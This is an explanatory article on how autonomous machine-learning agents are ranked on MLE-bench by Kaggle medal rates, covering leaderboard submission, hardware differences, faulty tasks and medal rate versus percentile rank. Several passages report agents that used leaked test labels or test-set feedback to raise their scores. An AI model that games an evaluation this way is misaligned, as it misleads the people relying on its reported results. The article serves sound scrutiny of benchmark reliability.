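# Medal rates and leaderboard ranks of autonomous machine-learning agents: what they show and what they do not

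## How agents are scored with Kaggle medals

An autonomous machine-learning agent is software that solves prediction problems without human help. It reads a description of the problem, writes code, trains statistical models on the data and submits a file of predictions. It is built around a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. Developers compare these agents mostly by how often their predictions would have won a medal on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The usual benchmark is MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions that OpenAI released in October 2024. Developers rank the agents by medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned a medal.

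Developers use the ranking to find designs worth copying. The benchmark also has a use in AI safety. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a measure of model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. They reasoned that an agent that does machine-learning engineering well could speed up AI research.

### One run, step by step

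In Detecting Insults in Social Commentary, one of the smaller competitions in the benchmark, the agent starts with 3,947 labelled online comments, 2,235 unlabelled ones, and a page of instructions. It must predict the missing labels. The language model writes a script that sets aside some of the labelled comments, trains a classifier on the rest, and measures how well the classifier does on the comments set aside. That measurement is the validation score. If the script crashes, the language model receives the error message and tries to fix the script. If the script works, the language model proposes a change, such as a different classifier, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the agent leaves one file of predictions, and a grading program compares it with the hidden labels to produce the test score, which alone decides the medal.

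Under the benchmark's rules, the agent cannot see the test score while it works, so it must choose among its own candidates by validation score. *ScienceFlow* (ScienceFlow Team, Huawei, 2026) formalizes this choice. The agent submits the candidate s with the highest validation signal V(s) among those it can produce within a budget B, and the grader then records the final result U(s). Because V predicts U imperfectly, the agent can miss medals that its other candidates would have earned. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran a simple agent on 14 MLE-bench competitions. The candidates with the best validation scores earned medals in 55.7% of runs. Choosing by hidden test score would have raised that to 60.4%.

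An agent consists of a language model, called the base model, and a scaffold, which is everything around it: the prompts, tools, memory and procedure for searching among possible solutions. (Some papers call the base model a "backbone" and the scaffold a "harness".) The base model supplies the ideas and the code. The scaffold determines what input the base model receives, what happens to that code, and when the run stops.

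Scaffolds vary a lot in how much of the work they prescribe. Many later scaffolds descend from AIDE, made by the company Weco AI. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE as keeping its scripts in a branching tree and applying three operations to the promising ones: draft a new solution, debug a broken one, or improve a working one. In OpenAI's experiments, AIDE kept prompting the base model until 24 hours had passed or the tree held 500 scripts. Two general-purpose scaffolds in the same experiments, OpenHands and MLAB, gave the base model a set of tools and let it end the run itself. The model tended to stop early, sometimes within the first few minutes, despite an instruction to use the whole day. Many newer scaffolds run the base model as a coding agent that opens files, executes commands and reads the error messages directly, so the surrounding program has less to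 do.

The scaffold and the base model both affect the medal rate. Chan and colleagues first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with three scaffolds. It earned medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. They then kept AIDE and changed the base model. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 16.9%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7.6% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 3.0%. Changing either the scaffold or the model could therefore roughly double the medal rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which of them was responsible for the result.

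### How OpenAI built the benchmark

Chan and colleagues began with the 5,673 completed competitions in Kaggle's public records. They removed community-organised competitions, whose quality Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. At least two machine-learning engineers reviewed each competition selected. A competition had to require skills relevant to present-day machine learning, have a description clear enough to work from, and use a metric that a local program could compute. They also excluded competitions whose data was widely used outside Kaggle, because a base model was more likely to have been trained on it. They kept 75 competitions and set aside seven more for developers to practise on. Most involve images, text, sound or tables, but a few are more unusual, such as finding ink in scans of carbonised ancient scrolls.

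The engineers sorted the 75 by how long an experienced practitioner would need to produce a sensible solution, leaving out the time a computer spends on training:

| Split | Competitions | Estimated human time |
|---|---|---|
| Low (also called Lite) | 22 | under 2 hours |
| Medium | 38 | 2 to 10 hours |
| High | 15 | more than 10 hours |

Kaggle often keeps a competition's test labels secret even after the competition has closed. In those cases OpenAI's team split off part of the public training data as a new test set, normally a tenth of it. A competition on New York taxi fares has 55 million training rows, and a tenth of those would have been much larger than the original test set of 9,914, so the team kept the original size. A competition on kidney images has only eight labelled samples, and the team used three of them as the test set. For the insults competition the original test labels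 were public, so the team kept the original test set.

Agents have therefore usually been tested on different cases from the people on the leaderboard, and have had less data to learn from. Chan and colleagues checked that Kaggle's example submissions scored about the same on the old and new test sets, and they expect the scores to be comparable, "especially on average". But in slides for a talk on the benchmark, they called the comparison with human baselines "not apples-to-apples".

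Agents are compared with human contestants using a saved copy of each competition's leaderboard. Kaggle keeps a public leaderboard, which contestants can see during the competition and tune their entries to, and a private one, which uses other data and settles the final order. OpenAI's team saved the private leaderboards between May and August 2024. Human contestants often had weeks or months, and in many competitions they could submit up to five files a day and see a public score for each. An agent gets a tool that checks whether its file has the right format but gives no score. But an agent entering a 2013 competition can use methods that nobody had in 2013.

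In the default setup, each attempt at a competition lasts 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10, a modest graphics processor. The agent must train a model to make its predictions and may not write them in by hand or look up other people's solutions. It attempts all 75 competitions three times to show how much the results vary by chance. Each complete pass is called a seed and takes 24 × 75 = 1,800 hours of graphics-processor time, so three take 5,400. OpenAI's team made the benchmark open to any method that produces a prediction file. Developers may depart from the default setup, but the team asked them to report their hardware, running time and any other differences.

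### Where the medal lines fall

Kaggle awards bronze, silver and gold medals by final rank, and the cut-offs depend on how many teams entered. MLE-bench applies the same rule to every competition, including some for which Kaggle gave no medals at all:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 |
| 250–999 | top 100 | top 50 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
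| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

Suppose 1,200 teams entered a competition. Bronze goes to the top 10%, which is the first 120 places, silver to the first 60, and gold to the first 12 (ten places plus one for every 500 teams). The grading program finds where the agent's test score would have ranked on the saved leaderboard. To earn any medal, the agent needs a score that would have ranked 120th or better, ahead of about 90% of the human teams.

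A medal requires beating a smaller share of the teams when the field is small. The insults competition had 50 teams, according to *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcomes of machine-learning experiments. Twentieth place was enough for bronze and fifth for gold. A competition on detecting skin cancer drew 3,308 teams, according to *SIIM-ISIC Melanoma Classification*, a record kept by the makers of the image-processing library Albumentations. Bronze there ended at 330th place and gold at 16th. In the middle band, bronze always extends to 100th place, which covers 40% of a field of 250 but only about 10% of a field of 999.

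An agent receives one of these medals without competing live, if its score on a rebuilt test set would have met the medal threshold of a past competition. None of them is therefore a Kaggle medal in the ordinary sense. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), which presents another such agent, explicitly warns of this.

### From medals to a medal rate

The medal rate is the percentage of runs that earn at least a bronze:

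medal rate = 100 × (runs with any medal) ÷ (75 × number of seeds)

A run scores one if it earns a bronze, silver or gold medal, and zero if it ends without a valid file. The latter rule mattered in 2024, when even o1-preview with AIDE produced a valid file in only 82.8% of runs. Each attempt is scored separately. A different measure, pass@8, gives the agent eight attempts at every competition and counts a success if any of them wins a medal. This raises the o1-preview figure from 16.9% to 34.1%, so pass@8 is not comparable to an ordinary medal rate.

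The smallest possible change in the medal rate is one medal divided by the number of runs. With one seed there are 75 runs, so one medal changes the rate by 100 ÷ 75 = 1.33 percentage points. With three seeds there are 225 runs, so it changes the rate by 0.44 points. The changes are larger within a split, which has fewer runs. With one seed, one medal changes the rate by 4.5 points in the Low split (22 runs) and by 6.7 points in the High split (15 runs).

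The best result in the original paper was a medal rate of 16.9%, or between 12 and 13 of the 75 competitions, for o1-preview with AIDE. This is an average over 16 seeds, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points (an estimate of how far the average would typically move if OpenAI repeated the experiment). Most of the medals came from the easier competitions in the Low split, where the medal rate was 34.3%, compared with 8.8% in Medium and 10.0% in High.

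That has since changed. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues at Google and Johns Hopkins University reported that their Pro² Agent won medals in 53 of 75 competitions (70.7%) with 24 hours and 57 (76.0%) with 48 hours, using one seed for each figure. Huawei's *ScienceFlow* agent had reached 70.22% in August 2026, winning 158 medals in 225 runs across three seeds with a 24-hour limit. One more medal would have matched Pro² Agent's 24-hour rate.

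The rise in medal rates from 17% to over 70% in two years is far too large to be due to rounding or luck, and it is good evidence that agents as a whole have improved at this kind of work. People also draw conclusions about agent design from the gaps among the leaders, but that evidence is weaker because some of those gaps are only one medal.

### From first place to better method

The usual conclusion from an agent's first-place rank is that its developers have found the better way of building agents. "Better" has to mean that another developer could use the method and, with the same base model and resources, build an agent that does better machine-learning work than one built with the rival method.

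In a recent example, Chen and colleagues built an agent that keeps an explicit record of what is limiting its performance and tests that record by experiment. From its results on MLE-bench and a second benchmark, they suggest that stronger autonomous research depends partly on keeping such a record. They are more careful than many, stating that the agents in their MLE-bench table used different language models, hardware and running times, so the table gives context rather than a controlled comparison. A reader who sees only the ranking would miss this caveat and the separate matched experiments they ran to test the method itself.

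An agent's rank is sound evidence about its method only if seven things are true, and these can fail in different ways. If the gap between two agents is due only to luck, there is no real lead to explain. A lead that comes from a stronger base model is real, but people are wrong to credit it to the agent's method.

1. The entries report the same thing. Two medal rates are comparable only if they cover the same competitions and treat failed or missing runs alike. The result of a single pass and an average over three are already different kinds of number.

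2. More medals mean better work. The rate gives a bronze the same credit as a gold, and a near miss the same credit as a blank file.

3. The gap exceeds chance. Language models vary from one attempt to the next, so the same agent will usually finish a second pass over the 75 competitions with a different total.

4. The agents had equal resources. Pro² Agent won four more medals in 48 hours than in 24, and both of its runs used a more powerful graphics processor than the one in OpenAI's default setup.

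5. The gain comes from the method that gets the credit. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview nearly doubled AIDE's medal rate in 2024 without any new idea about scaffolds. When a new scaffold and a new base model arrive together, the final score cannot separate them.

6. The agents earned their scores honestly. This means that no agent learned the hidden answers from a flaw in a task's files, steered by the test score during its run, or owed its medals to winning solutions that its base model had absorbed in training.

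7. The order would hold on other tasks. Kaggle problems arrive with tidy data and a fixed metric, whereas real AI research, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, may lack even a clear problem statement. The agent that is best at the first kind of work need not be best at the second.

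## How the leaderboard is assembled

Medal rates on OpenAI's official leaderboard are all based on the same 75 competitions, and developers use the same programs to grade predictions and average the results. But developers run their own agents, choose their own hardware and time limits, and submit their own results. On other leaderboards, the competitions, grading and averaging can differ too.

### From a run to a row

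The official leaderboard is a table on the front page of MLE-bench's GitHub repository. To get an agent listed, developers first run it on their own computers, usually three times through all 75 competitions. They then run OpenAI's grading program, which writes a report for each pass. For every competition, the report gives the agent's score, the thresholds for bronze, silver and gold, and whether the agent earned a medal.

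A second OpenAI script uses these reports to calculate the medal rate for each pass, then the mean of those rates and its standard error. The three passes in *ScienceFlow*, for example, won 54, 53 and 51 medals out of 75, or 72.00%, 70.67% and 68.00%. The mean of these rates is the published 70.22%.

Finally, the developers open a pull request, a public proposal to change the repository's files. It contains the grading reports, a line about the hardware and a new row for the table. GZL11 (2025), for example, proposed a row for Baidu's FM Agent and included reports on three passes. The row appears in the table when one of OpenAI's maintainers accepts the proposal.

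OpenAI does not rerun the agent. The maintainers can check the averages against the grading reports, but they cannot check the scores, because the reports do not include the predictions. The developers also have the hidden answers on their machines, because OpenAI's scripts build each test set there from Kaggle's public files. Readers therefore have to trust that the developers kept the answers away from the agent.

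Most of the scrutiny comes from outsiders who comment on the pull requests. In March 2026, BenMyoung opened *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* to propose a row for CobraAgent, made by the company Dalpha, whose medal rate of 79.11% would have put it first. A maintainer thanked the team and asked them only to resolve conflicts with other edits to the same files.

Two outside commenters asked harder questions, and one of them had gone through all 190 results in the repository for AI4Code, a competition to put the cells of a programming notebook in order. No other agent had scored above 0.836, which was below the 0.853 required for bronze, while CobraAgent had scored between 0.855 and 0.861. Dalpha responded by publishing sample code from five competitions, and the commenter noticed that the AI4Code files trained a different model from the one BenMyoung had named earlier. Dalpha had already explained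 that the code came from only one of the three passes and that the models varied between passes. That may fully explain the difference, but nobody outside the company can match the code to the submitted scores.

### What the columns show

In a version of the leaderboard from early 2026, the table has 26 entries and 11 columns:

| Column | What it contains | What a reader cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
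| Agent | The agent's name | Which version of the code produced the score |
| LLM(s) used | The base models (one team entered "undisclosed") | How much of the work each model did |
| Low, Medium, High, All | Four medal rates with standard errors | How many seeds the developers ran |
| Running time | Hours per competition, from 12 to 36 | What hardware the agent used in those hours |
| Date | The date of the entry | When OpenAI accepted it |
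| Known leakage | A tick if the developers noted that their agent used leaked test labels | Whether the other agents used them too |
| Source code available | A tick or a cross | Whether the published code is the code that ran |
| Grading reports available | A tick for all 26 entries | The predictions behind the scores |

The leaderboard has no column for processors, tokens, money or internet access. A second file in the repository describes the hardware, which ranges from a single V100, an old Nvidia graphics processor, to two of the much faster H100s. Some descriptions name more than one type of processor without listing which competitions ran on which. *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) gives the hardware for another Baidu agent as two A10s or two H20s, depending on the machine. CobraAgent used both an A100 with 80 GB of memory and an RTX 4060 with 16 GB.

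An agent's internet use is hard to determine even when its developers describe it. Dalpha wrote on its website that CobraAgent worked with "no network access", but BenMyoung mentioned in the discussion that the agent downloaded pretrained models while it ran. When a commenter pointed out the contradiction, BenMyoung explained that the phrase meant no web search, and Dalpha changed the wording. Some of the other agents search the web during a run. A useful column would have to distinguish between agents that search the web, agents that only download models, and agents that are fully offline.

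Fourteen of the 26 entries have a tick for source code. Six of those are OpenAI's entries from October 2024, so only 8 of the 20 entries from outside teams have one. In the top ten, only LoongFlow, MLEvolve and Leeroo have a tick. *ScienceFlow* lists ML-Master 2.0 and PiEvolve as open-source agents, but OpenAI's table has a cross for both, so the column is not definitive.

### What OpenAI requires and what it recommends

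Entrants must supply grading reports and count all 75 competitions in their overall score. Most of the rest, including the three seeds and separate results for each split, is only recommended. OpenAI describes the default time and hardware as "not a strict requirement". When commenters on the LoongFlow proposal complained that they could not tell how some agents had obtained their scores, a maintainer replied that source code and full details of the method were "not mandatory".

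Other benchmarks are stricter about running time. Terminal-Bench (2025), which tests agents on command-line tasks, received an entry from OpenBlock Labs that seemed to qualify for first place. The organisers then found that OpenBlock had changed the time limits. They believed it had acted in good faith, but because an agent with more time may do better, they replaced its score with a footnote until it resubmitted. On MLE-bench, a team may give its agent 12 hours or 36, and the leaderboard shows the difference only in the running-time column.

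OpenAI paused submissions on 24 April 2026 to prepare new criteria. Proposals can still arrive in the meantime, and their headline figures can appear before anyone reviews them. In one proposal, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) reported that an agent called Orze had won medals in 20 of the 22 competitions in the Low split. The result came from one seed, and warlockee acknowledged that OpenAI asks for three.

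The bigger problem is that the proposal replaces one of the 22 competitions in the official Low split. It leaves out the one on New York taxi fares, in which Orze won no medal, and includes Spaceship Titanic, which is not in the official split and in which Orze won gold. warlockee blamed the grader, which had supposedly inverted the score in the taxi competition, and wrote that the competition was not part of the split. On the official list, Orze has 19 medals out of 22, or 86.4% rather than 90.9%. The proposal says that it leaves out the taxi competition, but a reader would have to compare the two lists to notice that Spaceship Titanic took its place.

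### Missing runs and faulty tasks

Developers sometimes have no result for some competitions in a pass. OpenAI's script has an option that fills in the missing results with failing scores. Suppose an agent attempts 70 competitions and wins 42 medals. Its medal rate is 60% over the competitions it attempted, but 56% with padding, because the script divides by 75.

Padding stops developers from raising their rate by skipping hard competitions. A padded rate is a minimum, since the agent might have won medals in some of the missing runs. Five of the 26 entries carry a footnote about padding: LoongFlow, Leeroo, Operand and both entries for PiEvolve. PiEvolve's 24-hour entry and MLEvolve have the same medal rate, 61.33%, but only PiEvolve's includes padding. The table doesn't show how many results were missing.

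OpenAI has deliberately left faulty competitions unchanged. jvpoulos (2025), in *Fix champs-scalar-coupling to include test molecule structures*, reported a mistake in a chemistry competition in which contestants predict a property of molecules from their structures. OpenAI's preparation script removed the structures of the test molecules, so agents lacked the data they needed. A maintainer agreed that this was wrong and that the proposed correction looked right, but did not adopt it. The maintainer said OpenAI would release it with other corrections in a second version of the benchmark, and told entrants until then to "please proceed as if this issue was not present".

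If OpenAI corrected a competition, new leaderboard entries would not be comparable with older ones, which would still contain results from the faulty version. To make them comparable, every team would have to run its agent again on the corrected competition, and OpenAI could not do this for them without their code.

Known faults therefore remain in the scores. OpenAI lists faults in 11 of the 75 competitions, including five of the 22 in the Low split. In four of the 11, OpenAI made mistakes in preparing or packaging the data. In three others, the leaderboard is so crowded that the top score and the median differ very little. The remaining four have files that leak the answers.

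A fault that makes a competition equally hard for every agent lowers all the medal rates but doesn't change the ranking. A leak can change the ranking, because one agent may find it and another may not. Four competitions with three seeds each make 12 runs, which account for 5.3 percentage points of the medal rate. That is more than the 3.1-point gap between the first and fourth agents in the main table after OpenAI reorganised it in March 2026. Keeping the tasks fixed gives every agent the same test, but it also keeps the parts that don't measure skill.

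### Who is first

In early 2026, Disarray, an agent from a startup of the same name, led the official table with 77.78%. LoongFlow was second with 62.66%, and MLEvolve and PiEvolve shared third place with 61.33%. Disarray and LoongFlow each had a tick for known leakage.

One commenter on the LoongFlow proposal wanted such entries labelled on the leaderboard, and another wanted a separate leaderboard for agents that use feedback from the test set. OpenAI tried labels first, then moved Disarray and LoongFlow into a table of additional submissions. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article favourable to Baidu, dates the change to 23 March 2026 and calls Baidu's Famou-Agent 2.0 the undisputed leader. The table lists Baidu's FM Agent as Famou-Agent. Its lead is disputed, because a critic has argued that its published code also uses test scores.

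These were the highest rates in the repository in spring 2026, including the CobraAgent proposal. The medal counts assume three full passes, or 225 runs:

| Agent | Medal rate | Medals | Hours | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CobraAgent | 79.11% | 178 | 24 | Proposal still open in June 2026 |
| Disarray | 77.78% | 175 | 24 | Additional table |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | 64.44% | 145 | 24 | Main table |
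| AIBuildAI | 63.11% | 142 | 24 | Main table |
| MARS+ | 62.67% | 141 | 24 | Main table |
| LoongFlow | 62.66% | 141 | 24 | Additional table |
| MLEvolve | 61.33% | 138 | 12 | Main table |
| PiEvolve | 61.33% | 138 | 24 | Main table |

MARS+ and LoongFlow have the same number of medals, and their rates differ by 0.01 points only because one team rounded 62.666… up and the other truncated it.

The leader is CobraAgent, Disarray or Famou-Agent 2.0, depending on the date and which rows count. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues wrote "Ranked #1 (Feb 2026)" and, below it, "Currently Top-3" in *MARS*, a set of slides about the Google agent behind MARS+. Going by the dates in OpenAI's table, MARS+ arrived on 17 February and Famou-Agent 2.0 overtook it on 23 February, so MARS+ was first for six days, and only if Disarray does not count.

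Newer results have come out in papers, where the developers choose the comparison. In June, *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported 65.3% in 12 hours and called it the best result "among all existing methods", which is true only if Disarray and CobraAgent are left out. The official table lists the paper's agent at 61.33% with Gemini 3 Pro, and the higher figure comes from a run with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

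Two months later, *ScienceFlow* claimed a 4.92-point lead over the strongest reported baseline, with 70.22% against MLEvolve's 65.3%. Its main comparison omits LoongFlow, CobraAgent and Disarray, which scored 7.56 points higher than ScienceFlow. There is a good case for excluding Disarray, because its developers reported using feedback from the test set. CobraAgent is harder to classify, because its developers deny using such feedback and OpenAI has not ruled on the entry. A claim to the best result therefore depends partly on which entries are treated as eligible, and the headline figure does not show this.

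The second version of MLE-bench is supposed to fix some of this. OpenAI plans to correct the faulty competitions, archive the present leaderboard and replace it. The company had announced the new version by September 2025, and in spring 2026 still described it as upcoming. Pro² Agent's results from November 2026 still cover 75 competitions, as in the original version.

### Other leaderboards

Several websites compile their own MLE-bench rankings, mostly from published figures, and these can be badly out of date. In June 2026, Wizwand's *Machine learning engineering on MLE-bench (All)* ranked Leeroo first with 50.67%, although at least nine entries in OpenAI's repository had higher rates by then. It listed only five agents and dated all their results to January 2026, even though AIDE's was from October 2024. The site may have taken all five results from a single paper's comparison table.

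The same site's benchmark index splits MLE-bench into several rankings with different leaders. Wizwand's *machine learning engineering* lists EvoMaster first on "MLE-Bench Lite" with 75.8% and Leeroo first on "MLE-bench Low" with 68.18%. Lite and Low are the same split, and three agents in the main official table score 80.30% on it.

LLM Stats' *MLE-Bench Lite* leaderboard ranks base models instead of agents. In May 2026 its only entry, MiniMax M2.7, ranked first with 66.6%. MiniMax had reported the score itself, and the site listed no verified results. In March 2026 Steel.dev's MLE-bench page gave two conflicting top scores. A summary box listed about 17%, while the text below named Disarray as the leader with 77.78%.

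Upgini's leaderboard is more useful because it lets readers see whether an agent's rank changes under a different metric. It takes the runs that developers have submitted to OpenAI, keeps only the competitions with tabular data, and ranks the agents by a normalised score instead of by medals. Any problems with the submitted runs also affect Upgini's rankings.

OpenAI has published two sets of figures for its own first experiments. AIDE with o1-preview has a medal rate of 16.9% in the original paper and 17.12% on the leaderboard, a trivial difference. MLAB with GPT-4o has a rate of 0.8% in the paper and 1.60% on the leaderboard, twice as high. A developer who compares a new agent with an old one should therefore take both rates from the same source.

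## What a medal rate measures

OpenAI's table ranks agents by medal rate, which counts only whether each run reached bronze. An agent with a much higher rate can safely be assumed to have done better work. When two rates are similar, the agent with the higher one may not have done better work, and scoring the same runs another way can put a different agent first.

### Above and below the bronze line

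The main alternative is percentile rank, which reflects how much of the human field a submission beats. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, a paper on an agent built at Meta, calculate it as:

P = 100 × (N − R) ÷ (N − 1)

N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the submission's rank, with 1 as the best. First place scores 100 and last place scores 0.

In a competition with 1,200 teams, bronze ends at 120th place and gold at 12th. A submission in 120th place has a percentile rank of 100 × 1,080 ÷ 1,199, or 90.1. Here is what four different improvements to a single run would be worth, if a run without a valid file counts as zero:

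| Improvement | Effect on the medal count | Effect on percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| From no valid file to 1,140th place | None | +5.0 |
| From 1,140th to 540th place | None | +50.0 |
| From 121st to 120th place | One more medal | +0.1 |
| From 120th to 1st place | None (bronze becomes gold) | +9.9 |

Moving from 1,140th to 540th place is a rise from the 5th to the 55th percentile, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues give as an example of progress that medals do not reflect. Moving from 121st to 120th place is the smallest improvement in the table and the only one that raises the medal rate. In a single pass over 75 competitions, it adds 1.33 percentage points to the rate, as much as a rise from last place to first. So when an agent's scores fall close to a threshold, small random differences between runs can determine whether it earns a medal.

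The experiments in *MLE-World* show how much results below the medal threshold can vary without changing the medal rate. They compare plain AIDE with five versions that use predicted results to choose which scripts to run. Each of the six agents made 51 eight-hour runs, three in each of 17 competitions from the Low split. Four of them won 11 medals each, a medal rate of 21.6%, but their mean percentile ranks ranged from 36.9 for plain AIDE to 47.2 for a version called Fusion. Plain AIDE ended 11 runs without a valid submission and Fusion only two, which accounts for part of the difference. The agent with the most medals, 14, came third on mean percentile rank.

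In nine of the 17 competitions, none of the six versions won a medal in any run, so those competitions did not affect their ranking by medals. The versions still performed differently in them, and the medal rate leaves out those differences. In one competition, on identifying bird sounds, mean percentile ranks ranged from 0 to 36.6, though some of that spread is probably luck because each mean covers only three runs.

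A high medal rate can also hide a lot of failed runs. In the *MARS* paper, Chen and colleagues list two older agents that each made three passes over the 22 competitions of the Low split:

| Runs out of 66 | R&D-Agent | InternAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Any medal | 45 | 41 |
| Gold | 22 | 23 |
| Better than the median human | 49 | 52 |
| Valid submission | 51 | 66 |

R&D-Agent leads on medals, but 15 of its runs produced no valid file, while every InternAgent run produced one. The medal rate counts those 15 runs the same as InternAgent's runs that just missed bronze. Someone who needs a working model every time might reasonably prefer InternAgent.

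A medal rate counts bronze, silver and gold medals equally, which matters more as agents improve and more of their runs score above the bronze threshold. Chen and colleagues report 57 medals for Pro² Agent's 48-hour pass, a medal rate of 76.0%, and the rate would be the same whether all 57 were bronze or all were gold.

### Crowded leaderboards

OpenAI lists three competitions as having crowded leaderboards: two from Kaggle's Tabular Playground series and one about detecting toxic comments. All three are in the Low split, so they determine 14% of the medal rate there and 4% of the overall rate.

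When a thousand teams finish within a narrow range of scores, a tiny improvement can move an agent from the middle of the field to a medal, perhaps even straight to gold. The improvement may make no practical difference to anyone who uses the resulting model. In the *MLE-World* experiments, 18 runs attempted the December 2021 Tabular Playground competition. Four won gold, and the other 14 won no medal.

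A competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs is an even more extreme case, although it is not on OpenAI's list of crowded leaderboards. The metric is AUC, which equals 1.0 when a model ranks every photograph with a cactus above every photograph without one. Of the 1,221 teams, 150 scored exactly 1.0. Bronze extends only to 122nd place, so bronze, silver and gold all require a perfect score. An agent therefore gets gold for a score of 1.0 but no medal for 0.99996.

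Percentile rank has no sudden jump at the medal line, but it too is distorted when many scores are close together. One competition asks entrants to convert written English into the words a person would speak, such as "ten dollars" for "$10". Raising accuracy there from 0.964 to 0.990, a gain of 2.6 points, moves an entry from the 6th percentile to the 47th. That large reward is defensible because the error rate falls from 3.6% to 1.0%. It would be harder to defend on a leaderboard where all the scores are within a few hundredths of a point of each other.

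The handling of ties also affects percentile rank, so two papers can report quite different percentiles for the same submission. *MLE-World* defines percentile as the share of entries that a submission beats. A perfect score in the cactus competition wins gold but beats only 1,071 of 1,221 entries, which puts it at the 87.7th percentile. If tied submissions instead take the best rank in the tie, R is 1 for the same score and the formula gives 100.

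### What "medal level" says about people

A medal does not prove that an agent has matched the people who won one. Chan and colleagues compared o1-preview with human competitors, noting that it averaged seven golds in a pass over the benchmark, while Kaggle requires five for the title of Grandmaster. They also observed that only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions. But they attached serious caveats to the Grandmaster comparison.

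Some of the medals are hypothetical, because Kaggle awards none in its Tabular Playground practice series. People have less reason to spend weeks on a practice competition, so a top-10% place may be easier to reach there than in a competition with prize money.

The rebuilt test sets cause a different problem. All the human entrants in a competition shared one private test set, so if it was unusually easy, everyone's score went up and the order hardly changed. An agent usually has a different test set, but its medal still depends on the old human scores. If the new set is slightly easier, the agent gains on every human entrant. Chan and colleagues found that gold-medal submissions, like the example submissions, gave results consistent with the human leaderboards. This limits the likely error, but even a small shift could decide a medal on a crowded leaderboard.

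In at least one competition, where the task is to recognise short spoken commands, the new test set clearly differs from the original. OpenAI acknowledges two mistakes in its preparation script. Some speakers appear in both the training data and the test data, which makes the test easier. The test set also has a much larger range of labels than it should, which probably makes it harder. It is unclear which effect is greater, so a medal in this competition is weak evidence of how the agent would have done against the original entrants.

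Agents also have newer tools than the original competitors had. In the *MLE-World* experiments, 17 of 18 runs won gold in the insults competition, meaning they would have finished in the top five of 50 teams. Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model by 2026 standards, wrote the code, and the same agents won no medals in most of the other competitions. The insults competition took place in 2012, years before pretrained language models were available for classifying text. Their availability now probably explains much of the result.

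These problems affect the comparison with people more than the comparison between agents, since every agent has to meet the same thresholds. But they still affect how agents rank against each other. Nearly every agent wins a medal where the threshold is too low, and none does where it is too high, so the ranking depends on the remaining competitions, which nobody chose for that purpose.

### One table with two winners

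Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared their AIRA2 agent with nine others on 30 of the 75 competitions, five from the Low split, 20 from Medium and five from High. They reported medals and percentile ranks for each. The stronger of their two main versions uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as its base model. After 24 hours it leads CobraAgent, the agent from Dalpha, on one measure and trails it on the other. With three runs per competition, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

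| Result after 24 hours | CobraAgent | AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 15 | 37 |
| Silver | 33 | 22 |
| Bronze | 23 | 6 |
| No medal | 19 | 25 |
| Medal rate | 78.9% | 72.2% |
| Gold rate | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Mean percentile rank | 72.7 | 81.5 |

CobraAgent wins more medals than AIRA2 but far fewer golds. AIRA2's medal rate after 72 hours is 76.7%, still below CobraAgent's rate after 24. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use percentile rank as their main measure, and their summary puts AIRA2 first. They have good general reasons for this choice, and they report the medal rates beside the percentile ranks. Dalpha could use the same table to put CobraAgent first by medal rate.

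CobraAgent's lead depends on counting all medals equally. Suppose silver and bronze each count as one point and gold counts as g points. CobraAgent has 56 + 15g points and AIRA2 has 28 + 37g. The totals are equal when g = 28 ÷ 22, or about 1.27, and AIRA2 leads if gold is worth more than that.

AIRA2 also seems to have done fairly well in the runs where it missed a medal. The percentile ranks of its 90 runs add up to about 7,335. Even if all 65 of its medal-winning runs had scored 100, the other 25 would have needed to average at least 33 to reach that total. CobraAgent's total is about 6,543. If its 19 runs without a medal had also averaged 33, its medal-winning runs would have averaged only 83. So CobraAgent either did worse than AIRA2 when it missed a medal, won its medals by smaller margins, or both.

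CobraAgent reached a respectable standard more often, which suits a user with many routine problems. AIRA2 more often produced a solution near the top of the field, which matters more to a user who wants the best possible model for one problem. These results do not show which design is better, because AIRA2 ran on eight graphics processors and CobraAgent on one.

The same table contains smaller disagreements between measures. MARS+ and AIBuildAI have the same medal rate, 64.4%, but MARS+ won gold in 24.4% of its runs and AIBuildAI in 12.2%. PiEvolve and the original MARS both have a medal rate of 54.4%. PiEvolve has the higher gold rate, 27.8% to 18.9%, but MARS has the higher mean percentile rank, 60.4 to 54.1. Among the nine outside agents, CobraAgent is first on medals and percentile rank but sixth on golds. Counting golds instead of medals doesn't solve the problem, because it only moves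 the threshold higher up the leaderboard.

### The case for medals

Medals put scores from different competitions on a common scale, which is necessary for summarizing a whole benchmark in a single number. In one competition the score is an error in dollars, in another it is the share of correct answers, and in some a lower number is better. Averaging the raw scores would be meaningless, and *ScienceFlow* warns against comparing them across tasks for this reason.

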